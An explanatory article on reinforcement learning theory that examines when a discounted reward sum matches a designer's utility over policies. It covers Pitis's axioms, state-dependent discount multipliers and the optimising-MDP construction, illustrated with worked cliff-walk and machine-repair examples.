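# When the value a reinforcement learning agent maximises differs from the true utility of its policy, and when changing the discount factor closes the gap

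## Value, utility and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from experience. The agent might be a game-playing program, a robot or the controller of a chemical plant. At each step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A designer supplies the rewards, and the agent searches for the way of acting that collects the most reward over time. To score the agent's behaviour, most of the field shrinks each future reward by a constant factor for every step of delay and adds up the results.

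The designer also has preferences about how the agent should behave. These exist before anyone writes down a reward, and the agent's score may not match them. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silviu Pitis pointed out that constant discounting had worked well in games and other tasks with a clear objective, but that nobody had established that it suits general-purpose use, such as modelling human preferences. He then worked out how the agent's score and the designer's preferences can conflict.

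### States, rewards and values

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* is a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. In chess, it includes the position on the board, whose turn it is, and a few facts such as who may still castle. In each state s, the agent picks an *action* a. The state and action together determine the *reward* R(s,a), a single number, and the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. The *discount factor* γ is a constant that is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ.

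The *value* of a policy from a state s is the expected discounted sum of everything the agent will collect by following the policy from there:

V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀ is the reward for the first action, R₁ the reward for the second, and so on, and E is the average over all chance events, each weighted by its probability. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the same sum, except that the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy recommends, and then follows the policy.

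An infinite sum looks awkward to compute. But everything after the first reward is itself a discounted sum that starts one step later, so the value of a state depends only on the immediate reward and on the values of the states that may come next:

V(s) = R(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

where a is the action that the policy picks in s, and s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and a great many of the field's algorithms are ways of solving it.

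Bellman's own MDP of 1957 grew out of a problem about replacing equipment, so a machine makes a fitting example. The machine is either working or broken. When it works, the operator can run it gently, for a reward of 6 and no risk, or run it hard, for a reward of 9 and a one-in-two chance of finding it broken at the next step. When it is broken the only available action is to repair it, which costs 4 (a reward of −4) and always succeeds. Set γ to 0.9 and suppose that the operator always runs the machine gently. The Bellman equation for the working state is V(working) = 6 + 0.9·V(working), and the rest is arithmetic:

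V(working) = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60

V(broken) = −4 + 0.9·60 = 50

Would one hard run be an improvement? Its action value, with gentle running afterwards, is

Q(working, hard) = 9 + 0.9·(½·60 + ½·50) = 58.5

which is 1.5 less than 60. A policy is *optimal* when no other policy has a higher value from any state, and in an MDP there is a convenient test for it. If no single departure from a policy raises the value, no longer series of departures does either. Gentle running passes. The operator who runs the machine hard every time gets a value of about 49.7 from the working state.

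If γ changes to 0.5 and the machine stays the same, gentle running is worth 12 from the working state and hard running is worth 12.8. The optimal policy therefore switches from gentle to hard running, even though γ does not describe anything about the machine.

### Why the constant is below 1

The reason for using γ is mostly mathematical. Without discounting, the gentle operator earns 6 a step forever, so the total is infinite. The hard-running operator gets two hard runs, on average, for each repair, which comes to about 4.67 a step, and that total is infinite too. Comparing totals therefore can't separate the two policies, even though the gentle one earns more per step. With γ at 0.9 and no reward above 9, no discounted total can exceed 90, so the totals can be compared again.

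The literature states this motive fairly openly. For example, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduces discounting to avoid the "technical problem" of a reward sum that may diverge. Any non-negative weights with a finite sum would solve this problem, such as counting the first thousand steps equally and ignoring the rest. A constant discount factor is the most common choice. It is also more practical than the thousand-step rule because it weights future rewards the same way from every step, so one Bellman equation applies throughout and there is no need to track how many steps remain.

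Discounting also makes values easier to compute. An algorithm can start with any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and get a new guess. With γ below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 an error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 rounds. This kind of update is called a contraction, and Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the standard convergence guarantees to it.

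These are good engineering reasons to use γ, but they are not evidence of what anyone prefers. For example, a designer may pick 0.99 because training behaves well at that value, which doesn't show that anyone discounts future rewards at that rate. Discounting is part of the problem itself in some tasks, such as investing money at a fixed interest rate or controlling a process that has the same small chance of ending at every step. For other tasks, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) calls discounting *artificial*, because someone imposes γ to keep the sum bounded, which makes it part of the solution method.

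Designers often know their real objective, and it differs from the discounted sum. According to *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the objective is frequently the undiscounted total, and practitioners optimise the discounted sum because their methods have numerical problems when γ gets close to 1. For tasks that never end, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) recommends the average reward per step, which would rank the two machine operators correctly without γ.

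The substitution can lead an agent to avoid its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), which describes discounting as "a kind of mathematical hack dating back to Bellman", gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at one end, where the agent tries to minimise its total cost. Without discounting, a policy that never reaches the goal and keeps incurring costs has an infinite total cost, so it can't be optimal if the goal can be reached at finite cost. With discounting, its total cost is finite. At a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, that total is 10, so if reaching the goal costs 12 after discounting, the optimal policy is to stay away from it. A careful choice of γ can prevent this, but the designer must already know what the right answer looks like.

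Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue reviewed the research on human choices over time in 2002 and found little empirical support for the discounted model, which assumes that people discount at a constant rate. Pitis cites their review but rightly doesn't rest his case on it. People break many rules that they would endorse on reflection, so we can't determine from their actual choices how a rational designer ought to weigh the future.

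### Utility over prospects

To compare the agent's score with the designer's preferences, we must express those preferences as numbers too, which requires deciding what the designer is ranking.

Complete histories of what happened, called trajectories, are the obvious candidates, but they are awkward to judge. Suppose a courier robot crosses a frozen lake, the ice holds, and the parcel arrives on time. The crossing was still a gamble, and judging it requires an assumption about what the robot would have done if it had fallen through. The trajectory contains no record of that, because the ice held. It is also unclear whether the judge should grade the robot's decision or its luck.

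Policies alone have a different defect. If an environment has two regions with no way to move between them, a designer may prefer policy A in the first and policy B in the second, so we can't say which policy is better without specifying the region.

Pitis therefore takes the *prospect* as his basic object. A prospect is a starting state and the policy that the agent follows from there, with all chance events still unresolved. The policy may change over time, so it can be "wait one step, then go". Pitis also assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the date or on what happened before the starting state.

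With prospects in hand, he can use a classic result of decision theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, meaning gambles that deliver one prospect or another with stated probabilities. (A certain prospect counts as a lottery with one ticket.) The designer's preferences between lotteries have to meet four conditions:

- *Asymmetry*: if the designer strictly prefers A to B, the designer does not also strictly prefer B to A.
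- *Negative transitivity*: if A is no better than B, and B is no better than C, then A is no better than C.
- *Independence*: if the designer prefers A to B, then mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B. No prospect is so wonderful or so terrible that the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

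If and only if all four hold, one can assign to every prospect a number U, its *utility*, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique except for their scale and zero point, so doubling all of them or adding 10 to each leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. The relative sizes of differences are meaningful, because a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large on every permissible scale.

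If the worst prospect in a set has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 100, the designer is indifferent between a prospect with a utility of 70 and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

Decision theorists have argued about these conditions for decades, especially independence, which people predictably violate in experiments. Pitis doesn't defend the conditions at length, and he concedes that nobody ever faces most of these choices in practice, because an agent only chooses between prospects that begin in its current state. To compare prospects with different starting states, he imagines a designer who chooses from behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing which state the agent will start in. This is partly realistic, since the designer of a program can set its internal state to anything. Still, utilities over prospects are much easier to define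 than to elicit from a person.

Value and utility are now both numbers attached to the same object, a starting state with a policy. V is what the agent maximises and U is what it ought to maximise. But they have quite different origins. V is built up from rewards, one step at a time, with the same γ at each step. The theorem supplies one number for the whole future, and it contains no promise that this number breaks down into step-by-step rewards, let alone with a constant multiplier. (The multiplier might have to vary with state and action, in which case it is a discount function, written Γ(s,a).)

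### A walk along a cliff

Pitis has a small example in which the breakdown fails. An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever, always in the same direction. There are three parallel paths, high (H), middle (M) and low (L). At each step the agent can stay on its path or jump down one level, and it can never climb back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

| Start | Plan | Utility U |
|---|---|---|
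| H | stay high forever | 50 |
| M | stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| L | stay low forever | 100 |
| H | jump down at once | 70 |
| H | stay one step, then jump down | 60 |
| M | jump down at once | 80 |
| M | stay one step, then jump down | 70 |

An agent that starts jumping keeps jumping until it reaches the low path, where it stays. Under "jump down at once", an agent starting at H therefore reaches the middle path after one step and the low path after two.

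These utilities make sense if the low path is the best place to be, the high path is tolerable, and the middle path is miserable for an agent that never leaves it. An agent on the high path should accept a moment in the middle to reach the low path, so jumping at once (70) has higher utility than staying high (50). Delay lowers utility by 10 on both the high and middle paths. The designer would trade a life on the high path for a coin toss between a life on the low path and a life on the middle one.

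No MDP with these three states and a fixed discount factor can reproduce all seven utilities, whatever γ and rewards the designer picks. Yet nothing in the example looks irrational: it is deterministic, and the best policy is clearly to get down.

How much that matters depends on what the designer needs from the value function. If the policy that maximises V is also the best by U, which on the cliff means going down without delay, and the agent finds it, errors elsewhere in the table may be harmless. But agents often fall short of the optimal policy. Machine learning is approximate, and Pitis suggests that general-purpose objectives may be so complex that every intelligent agent, human or artificial, remains short of the optimum. Such an agent has to choose among suboptimal policies, and so does a designer with two half-trained agents and a single budget. The designer therefore also has to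 ask whether V scores those policies reliably.

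## Testing whether preferences can be written as rewards and discounts

Suppose a designer has assigned utilities to prospects, as in the cliff example. To turn these utilities into an objective for an agent, the designer must split each one into a reward for the next step and a multiplier on the utility of everything after it. Pitis proves that this is possible if the designer's preferences satisfy one assumption and seven axioms. The multiplier may differ between states and actions, so satisfying these conditions does not by itself justify a constant γ.

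Four of the axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the other three concern plans over time. Each axiom excludes some preferences that a sensible person might hold, though all of them look mild.

### Questions for the designer

Take the courier robot again, which can carry parcels across the frozen lake or around it by road. Four of the requirements need only a short question each:

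- *Markov preference*: would the ranking of two plans from the same state change if the robot had arrived there at another time or by another route? It would for a designer who wants the robot to avoid the ice only after two crossings on the same day. The usual repair is to include the number of crossings in the state.
- *Asymmetry*: does the designer ever strictly prefer the road to the ice and also the ice to the road, from the same state? Someone who picks the road before lunch and the ice after lunch, when nothing relevant has changed, fails.
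- *Negative transitivity*: can differences that don't matter add up to one that does? A designer may find delivery at 9:00 no better than at 9:01, 9:01 no better than 9:02, and so on for an hour, and still find 9:00 better than 10:00.
- *Continuity*: is there any chance of an injury small enough to accept for a faster delivery? A designer who wants faster deliveries but answers "no" fails.

*Independence* fails for many designers who put a limit on an average. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows this for problems that maximise one reward subject to a constraint on another. Suppose the designer wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the expected number of broken parcels is at most 1. Plan A makes 5 deliveries and breaks nothing. Plan B makes 9 and breaks 2, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot carries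 out its plan or spends the day in the garage. Plan A then averages 2.5 deliveries and no breakages, while B averages 4.5 deliveries and 1 breakage. This puts B within the limit, so the designer now prefers it. The change violates independence because the same coin toss was added to both plans, which should not affect their ranking.

The fifth axiom, *irrelevance of unrealizable actions*, requires indifference between two policies that lead to the same process from a given state. Suppose neither policy ever takes the robot to the harbour, but one would drive it into the water there. A designer who prefers the other policy for this reason violates the axiom. Often the designer is really worried that the robot might end up at the harbour after all, in which case the model should give that event a positive probability.

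*Dynamic consistency* requires the designer to rank plans the same way just before and just after an action. "Take action a, then follow plan Π" must be better than "take a, then follow plan Ω" exactly when Π is better than Ω from wherever a leads. Bowling and colleagues mention a familiar failure from behavioural economics, in which a person prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, on the hundredth day, takes the $100 instead of waiting one more day. Pitis's axiom applies while the next state is still unknown, so Π can be better than Ω on average even if it is worse in one of the possible next states.

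The last axiom, *horizon continuity*, requires that if the robot follows Π for n steps and then switches to Ω, the utility approaches that of following Π forever as n grows. A designer who wants an archive to last forever and regards any eventual deletion as total failure has preferences that violate this axiom. For that designer, a plan that deletes the archive after a million steps is not nearly as good as one that never deletes it.

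Preferences based on average reward per step also violate this axiom. If the machine from the previous section runs gently for a million steps and hard ever after, its long-run average reward is the same as if it had always run hard. Extending the gentle period doesn't change this, so the average never approaches that of running gently forever.

Values in an ordinary MDP satisfy all seven axioms if γ is below 1, or if γ equals 1 and the task ends. The converse is false, because the preferences in the cliff example are rational but don't fit any fixed discount factor.

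### Deriving the reward and the multiplier

Write aΠ for the plan "take action a, then follow Π". Pitis's Theorem 3 states that there is a reward R(s,a) and a positive multiplier Γ(s,a) such that, for every state s, action a and plan Π,

U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a)·E[U(s′,Π)]

This is the Bellman equation with Γ(s,a) in place of γ. To prove it, fix s and a and let only the later plan Π vary. The designer can score Π before the action or just after it:

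F(Π) = U(s,aΠ)

G(Π) = E[U(s′,Π)]

By dynamic consistency, F and G rank all plans in the same order, but this doesn't guarantee that F can be written as R + Γ·G, with a reward R and a discount Γ. If three plans score 1, 2 and 3 under G and 1, 4 and 9 under F, the order is the same, but no single R and Γ fit all three plans.

Lotteries supply what is missing. Pitis treats a plan that includes a coin toss as a lottery over plans, so both F and G are expected utilities for the same preferences over lotteries. Take any three plans and call the best of them B, the worst W and the other one Π. Some probability p makes the designer indifferent between Π and a gamble that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. F and G must agree on p, because it belongs to the designer's preferences and not to either scale:

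F(Π) = F(W) + p·[F(B) − F(W)]

G(Π) = G(W) + p·[G(B) − G(W)]

In the example, G puts the middle plan halfway between the other two, so F would have to give it 5 instead of 4. Eliminating p from the two equations gives F(Π) = R + Γ·G(Π), where

Γ = [F(B) − F(W)] / [G(B) − G(W)]

R = F(W) − Γ·G(W)

Any three plans therefore lie on one rising straight line on a graph of F against G, so all plans lie on the same line. If every plan has the same score, any positive Γ works, with R adjusted to match. Γ is the fraction of the gap between two later plans that remains when the designer evaluates them from one step earlier.

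Horizon continuity is not needed for this proof, but together with dynamic consistency it guarantees that if any optimal plan exists, there is an optimal policy that chooses actions from the current state alone. Suppose a plan is optimal from every state. The agent loses nothing by following the plan's first rule for one step and then restarting the plan, because no continuation can beat the optimal plan. By the same argument, it can follow the first rule for any finite number of steps before restarting. Horizon continuity then implies that following that rule forever is also optimal.

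Economists had derived related results long before. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for discounted utility, for streams of consumption without uncertainty. In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus studied gambles that resolve over time, which are similar to prospects. Pitis drew on their work for dynamic consistency.

### The cliff with a multiplier for each step

Pitis gives one set of rewards and multipliers that fits the cliff example. The two letters in each label stand for the paths before and after the step, so HM is a jump from the high path to the middle one.

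| Step | Reward R | Multiplier Γ |
|---|---|---|
| LL (stay low) | 10 | 0.9 |
| ML (jump to low) | −10 | 0.9 |
| MM (stay in the middle) | 0 | 0.875 |
| HM (jump to the middle) | −2 | 0.9 |
| HH (stay high) | 25 | 0.5 |

All seven of the designer's utilities follow from these numbers:

- Stay low forever: U = 10 + 0.9·U, so U = 100.
- Stay in the middle forever: U = 0 + 0.875·U, so U = 0.
- Stay high forever: U = 25 + 0.5·U, so U = 50.
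- From M, jump at once: −10 + 0.9·100 = 80.
- From M, stay one step and then jump: 0 + 0.875·80 = 70.
- From H, jump at once: −2 + 0.9·80 = 70.
- From H, stay one step and then jump: 25 + 0.5·70 = 60.

The values for longer delays change as horizon continuity requires. An agent that stays high for two steps before jumping gets 55, and one that stays for three gets 52.5, so the values approach 50, the value of staying high forever. On the middle path, the corresponding values are 61.25 and about 53.6, and they eventually fall to 0.

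The table also shows that a constant γ cannot work, because the high and middle paths need different discounts. From H, jumping at once is worth 20 more than staying forever (70 against 50). If both plans begin with one more step on the high path, the gap shrinks to 10 (60 against 50), so Γ(HH) must be 10/20 = 0.5. From M, the gap between jumping and staying is 80, and one more step on the middle path reduces it to 70, so Γ(MM) must be 70/80 = 0.875.

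### What the utilities leave open

The designer's utilities don't determine the other three multipliers. For HM they supply only one equation, 70 = R + 80Γ, which many pairs of R and Γ satisfy. To determine both values, the designer would also need to give the utility of jumping from the high path to the middle and then staying there forever. Pitis's numbers imply a utility of −2. If the designer says 10 instead, Γ(HM) is 0.75 and R(HM) is 10.

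Further questions about prospects cannot determine the reward and multiplier for LL or ML, because an agent that has reached the low path can only stay there, which leaves no two continuations to compare. A reward of −10 with a multiplier of 0.9 gives the jump from M a utility of 80, and so does a reward of 30 with a multiplier of 0.5. Both pairs lead to the same decisions, as long as nobody changes the rewards afterwards.

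The zero point of the utility scale is also free, and here a variable multiplier changes a rule that many designers rely on. Add a constant c to every utility. For the formula to remain true, each reward has to become

R(s,a) + c·(1 − Γ(s,a))

With a fixed γ, raising all utilities by a constant adds the same amount to every reward, so in a task that never ends a uniform bonus only shifts all utilities equally. This fails with the cliff's multipliers, where raising all utilities by 10 means adding 1 to the rewards for LL, ML and HM, 1.25 to the reward for MM, and 5 to the reward for HH. *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1983) had already given the same correction, as a corollary, for streams of consumption, where the multiplier depends on current consumption.

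A uniform change to the rewards can therefore change the best policy. Suppose a designer subtracts 5 from every reward on the cliff to make the agent hurry. Staying low forever is now worth 50, jumping from M is worth 30, and jumping from H is worth 20. Staying high forever is worth 40, so the agent stays where it is. The low multiplier on the high path shrinks the future penalties there, so the change has the opposite of its intended effect.

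This result depends on the choice of reward and multiplier for LL, which seemed not to matter because a reward of 50 and a multiplier of 0.5 fit the original utilities equally well. If the designer starts from those numbers and again subtracts 5 everywhere, jumping from H is worth 52.4 and staying high is worth 40, so the agent still jumps.

Tasks that end show a milder form of the same effect. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a task has a discount of zero at its end, even if the discount is constant everywhere else. A penalty for each step can therefore change the best policy by making it more attractive to end the task early.

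### What a constant discount requires

If the seven axioms allow the multiplier to vary, making it constant requires a further condition. Koopmans had such a condition. *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) puts it in a simple form, requiring that trade-offs between today and tomorrow not depend on consumption after tomorrow. Epstein shows that the corresponding condition for uncertain consumption makes his variable multiplier constant.

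For example, suppose two routes lead to the same depot. The first gives a reward of 5 and multiplies the utility from the depot onwards by 0.5. The second gives no reward and multiplies that utility by 0.9. If the utility from the depot onwards is 10, the first route is better, with 10 against 9. If it is 20, the second is better, with 18 against 15. With equal multipliers, the utility after arrival would add the same amount to both routes and so could not affect the choice. A designer can therefore rule out a constant discount if the choice between two routes to the same place should ever depend on how good things are after arrival.

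Consumption in successive years can vary freely, but many sequences of steps in a decision problem are impossible. For example, an agent on the low path can't take a step on the high path next. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) say this is why they need a stronger condition, called additivity. Roughly, it requires that what came before not affect how much a later difference matters, even inside a lottery. Every multiplier then equals 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. A constant γ can then be represented as a chance of 1 − γ that the task ends at each step.

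### Multipliers above 1

The axioms set no upper limit on the multiplier at any single step, unlike the related results of Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983). Pitis reports their limit as 1, and in Epstein's theorem the multiplier is strictly below 1.

The argument for the ceiling on Γ, slightly shortened, assumes that the designer has preferences over all trajectories, that any step can follow any other, and that utilities are bounded. If two trajectories' utilities differ by 1, putting the same step in front of both makes the difference Γ, and repeating that step n times makes it Γⁿ. If Γ is 1.2, the difference exceeds 9,000 after 50 repetitions and keeps growing without limit, which contradicts the assumption of bounded utilities.

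Pitis objects to the choice of trajectories. In his framework only prospects need utilities, and a single trajectory may have none. Even if every plausible trajectory had to have a bounded utility, it may be impossible to repeat one step forever. For example, a chess program doesn't need to assign a utility to a game in which White moves the king's pawn from e2 to e4 on every turn.

Koopmans's theory had a related problem. Bleichrodt and colleagues explain that he never stated which consumption streams the preferences in his theory covered, and that ranking all of them forces utility to be bounded, which he had not anticipated. They remove the bound by covering only streams that are as good as some constant stream and whose distant future has little effect on their ranking. Both cases support Pitis's point that a designer shouldn't have to rank impossible futures. This only removes an argument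 for capping the multiplier at 1, and doesn't show that anyone needs a higher one.

On the original cliff, Γ(HH) has to be below 1 anyway, because an agent can stay on the high path for as long as it likes. Longer and longer delays before the jump would otherwise violate horizon continuity. Pitis therefore changes the example so that a walker who tries to stay high trips half the time and slides to the middle path. He sets Γ(HH) to 1.2 and leaves the other numbers alone. A walker who keeps trying to stay high, and who heads for the low path after a slip, has the utility

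U = 25 + 1.2·(½·U + ½·80)

which gives U = 182.5. Along the trajectory on which the walker never trips, the discounted rewards add up to infinity. But the probability of staying up for n steps is ½ⁿ, and the weight on the reward after those steps is 1.2ⁿ, so its expected contribution shrinks like 0.6ⁿ.

The example proves that a multiplier above 1 can be consistent with the axioms, but it is less clear who would hold these preferences. The walker slips after two attempts on average, yet this short stay followed by a descent has a higher utility than a whole life on the low path, whose utility is 100.

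Whether the walker's utility is finite also depends on the chance of tripping. If that chance falls from one half to one tenth, the contributions grow like 1.08ⁿ and the sum is infinite, even though the designer's reward and multiplier are unchanged. Anyone who uses multipliers above 1 therefore needs to check them together with the transition probabilities.

*Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) gives a general way to check that discounted sums are finite when there are finitely many states. It uses a matrix whose entries are the probability of moving from one state to another, multiplied by the discount on that move. If the spectral radius of this matrix (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1, the sums are finite, even if some of the discounts are above 1.

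Their main application is asset pricing, where such discounts arise because an investor values a payoff more when it arrives in bad times. In a standard model with a yearly discount factor of 0.98 and a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a 3% fall in consumption gives a multiplier of 0.98/0.97², or about 1.04. These multipliers apply to prices rather than utilities, but the recursion has the same form.

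### Starting from histories

Bowling and colleagues derive nearly the same formula in a different way. Their designer ranks finite histories of observations and actions, and lotteries over them, without reference to any particular environment. They keep the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and add one axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. If the same step t is added to the start of two histories A and B, the axiom requires the difference in utility between tA and tB to be γ(t) times the difference between A and B, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1.

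To express this as a preference, they use two lotteries, between which the designer must be indifferent:

- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses. The designer then doesn't mind which history the extra step delays, even if one history is much better than the other.

The formula follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Equating the expected utilities of the two lotteries and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

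u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A)

where the reward r(t) is the utility of experiencing t and nothing else. Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences over histories have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. Because the empty history fixes the zero point, the designer can rescale the rewards but can't shift them.

Bowling and colleagues' axiom assumes that the discount is between 0 and 1. They also consider the axiom without the upper limit. It is then equivalent to a condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call memorylessness, under which putting the same past in front of two futures never changes which one is better. (The equivalence requires a positive multiplier, because a multiplier of 0 would make all futures equally good.) Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already derived a reward and a positive multiplier with no upper limit from memorylessness,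 so their result allows the stumbling walker's multiplier of 1.2, which Bowling and colleagues' theorem excludes.

Allowing finite histories also gives the designer more to compare. In the cliff example, comparing prospects could not determine Γ(LL), because life on the low path never stops. If a history can stop, one step on the low path might be worth 10 and two steps 19. The second step then adds 9 where the first added 10, so the multiplier is 0.9. But the designer now has to judge lives that end after one or two steps, and there is a separate dispute about whether finished histories are suitable objects of preference at all.

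The approaches also treat the infinite future differently. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its distribution over histories so far is always at least as good. This definition covers designers who care about average reward, whom horizon continuity excludes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume that the utilities of policies over an infinite future exist. Pitis's axioms are therefore not the only reasonable test. A designer whose preferences violate horizon continuity may still be able to use a reward function, though not one with a discount below 1.

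### When people fail the test

Human preferences often violate these conditions. Bleichrodt and colleagues identify stationarity, a relative of dynamic consistency, as the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model. This axiom states that removing a shared first period from two streams doesn't change their ranking. Observed violations led economists to alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount steeply over the near future and more gently later.

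As with the evidence against constant discounting, Pitis replies that his theory concerns how a rational agent should choose. He expects people to make mistakes because their time and computing power are limited. Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, since a chess player who blunders still wants to win.

This is a good answer to evidence about slips, but people stand by some violations after reflection. The designer who limits expected breakages to 1 may still endorse that rule after thinking it over. Bowling and colleagues object that such a designer will change plans without learning anything new about either one. Before the coin toss, the designer prefers plan B, but if the coin sends the robot out to work, B exceeds the limit and the designer switches to A. The designer could avoid the switch by insisting that the limit covers the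 garage days too. But then the right plan for a robot already on the road depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues find that hard to accept, but a designer who accepts it has no reason to give up the limit.

The normative reply also doesn't explain how to repair inconsistent answers, which a designer can give like anyone else. In the choice between $100 and $110, if waiting has no reward of its own, its daily multiplier is constant, and utility is proportional to money, then consistency requires one of two corrections. The designer can wait for the $110 in both cases, which implies a daily multiplier above 0.909, or take the $100 in both cases, which implies one below 0.909. The axioms permit either, so the designer has to judge which answer to correct. At a daily multiplier of 0.909, $100 in 100 days is worth less than one cent today,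 and most designers would probably want to correct the impatient answer once they saw that figure.

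## Building a fixed-discount problem with the same best policy

If a designer's preferences satisfy the seven axioms, a reward and a multiplier for each state and action reproduce them exactly. But most reinforcement learning algorithms expect one constant γ, and no constant fits the preferences in the cliff example. In Theorem 6, Pitis shows that for any γ that is at least 0 and below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct values, according to the designer's utilities, for following the best policy and for taking any other action once before following it. This reward function and γ, together with the original states, actions and transition probabilities, form the *optimising MDP*.

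### The recipe and its proof

Write π* for the designer's optimal policy, U*(s) for the utility of following it from state s, and U*(s,a) for the utility of taking action a once and following π* afterwards. Choose γ and set

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ·E[U*(s′)]

The Bellman equation adds γ times the value of the next state to each reward, so the formula subtracts that amount in advance.

The proof starts with the actions that π* itself takes. For these, U*(s,a) is the same as U*(s), and the formula rearranges to

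U*(s) = R(s,π*(s)) + γ·E[U*(s′)]

We can apply the same equation to the next state, then to the one after it, and so on. After n rounds, U*(s) equals the expected discounted reward from the first n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected utility from the state the agent has reached. If the utilities are bounded, this last term shrinks to zero as n grows. That leaves only the expected discounted reward, which is the value of π*, so V(s) = U*(s) when the agent follows π*.

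For any other first action, the action value is R(s,a) + γ·E[U*(s′)], which equals U*(s,a) by construction. Since π* is the designer's best policy, U*(s,a) never exceeds U*(s), so taking one different action and then following π* never raises the value. This is enough to make π* optimal in the MDP, as it was for the gentle operator of the machine. The optimal values V* and Q* therefore equal the utilities U*(s) and U*(s,a).

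R is unique by the same equation. If V* and Q* match the utilities, then U*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·E[U*(s′)], and only one R satisfies this. Matching V* alone would not make R unique. On the cliff, the designer could lower the reward for staying high to −1,000 without changing V*, because the optimal policy never collects that reward.

### When the recipe applies

The recipe works only if an optimal policy exists. If an agent may name any number below 100 and receives that number as its utility, no choice is best. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Sargent and Stachurski show that an optimal policy exists if every multiplier is at or below some bound less than 1. The original cliff meets this condition with a bound of 0.9. They also prove a result under weaker conditions.

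The utilities must be bounded too. Pitis includes this condition in his definition of an MDP, which allows only bounded rewards. Suppose instead that an agent moves along an endless row of states, with no choices to make, and the utility doubles from each state to the next (1, 2, 4 and so on). At γ = 0.9 the recipe gives rewards of −0.8, −1.6, −3.2 and so on. Their discounted sum is minus infinity, although every utility is positive. This can't happen with finitely many states and actions.

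Theorem 6 guarantees that π* is optimal by V, but a designer also wants every policy that is optimal by V to be optimal by U. The axioms of dynamic consistency and horizon continuity ensure this. A policy that is optimal by V takes only actions that lose nothing when π* is followed afterwards, so the same argument applies as the one used to show that an optimal policy can choose actions from the current state alone.

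Without horizon continuity, the recipe can make worse policies optimal too, as in the machine example. Suppose the designer cares only about average reward per step, so that gentle running has a utility of 6. One hard run or one repair, followed by gentle running forever, also averages 6. At γ = 0.9 the recipe therefore assigns a reward of 0.6 to every step, and every policy has a value of 6. Gentle running is still optimal, but so is running the machine hard every time, which averages only about 4.67 under the original rewards.

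The construction still works when a multiplier is above 1, as long as the utilities stay finite. The stumbling walker from the previous section has a multiplier of 1.2 on the high path and a best utility of 182.5 there. At γ = 0.9, the reward for trying to stay high is 182.5 − 0.9·(½·182.5 + ½·80), or about 64.4, and the value of trying forever is again 182.5.

### The cliff with one discount factor

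On the original cliff, the optimal utilities are 100 from the low path, 80 from the middle and 70 from the high path. At γ = 0.9 the recipe gives these rewards:

| Step | U*(s,a) | 0.9·U*(s′) | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL (stay low) | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| ML (jump to low) | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| MM (stay in the middle) | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| HM (jump to the middle) | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| HH (stay high) | 60 | 63 | −3 |

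An agent that jumps at once gets −10 + 0.9·100 = 80 from the middle path and −2 + 0.9·80 = 70 from the high path, as the designer wants. But staying high forever is worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30, and staying in the middle forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The designer gave these plans utilities of 50 and 0, so both values are wrong and their order is reversed.

Choosing another γ changes the numbers but leaves the order reversed:

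| | Stay high forever | Stay in the middle forever |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's utility | 50 | 0 |
| Value at γ = 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Value at γ = 0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| Value at γ = 0.875 | −10 | 0 |
| Value at γ = 0.9 | −30 | −20 |
| Value at γ = 0.99 | −930 | −920 |

Pitis proves the reversal from the rewards, which for a general γ are 70 − 80γ for staying in the middle and 60 − 70γ for staying high. The reward for staying in the middle is therefore always larger by 10·(1 − γ), and the discounted sum of this difference over infinitely many steps is exactly 10.

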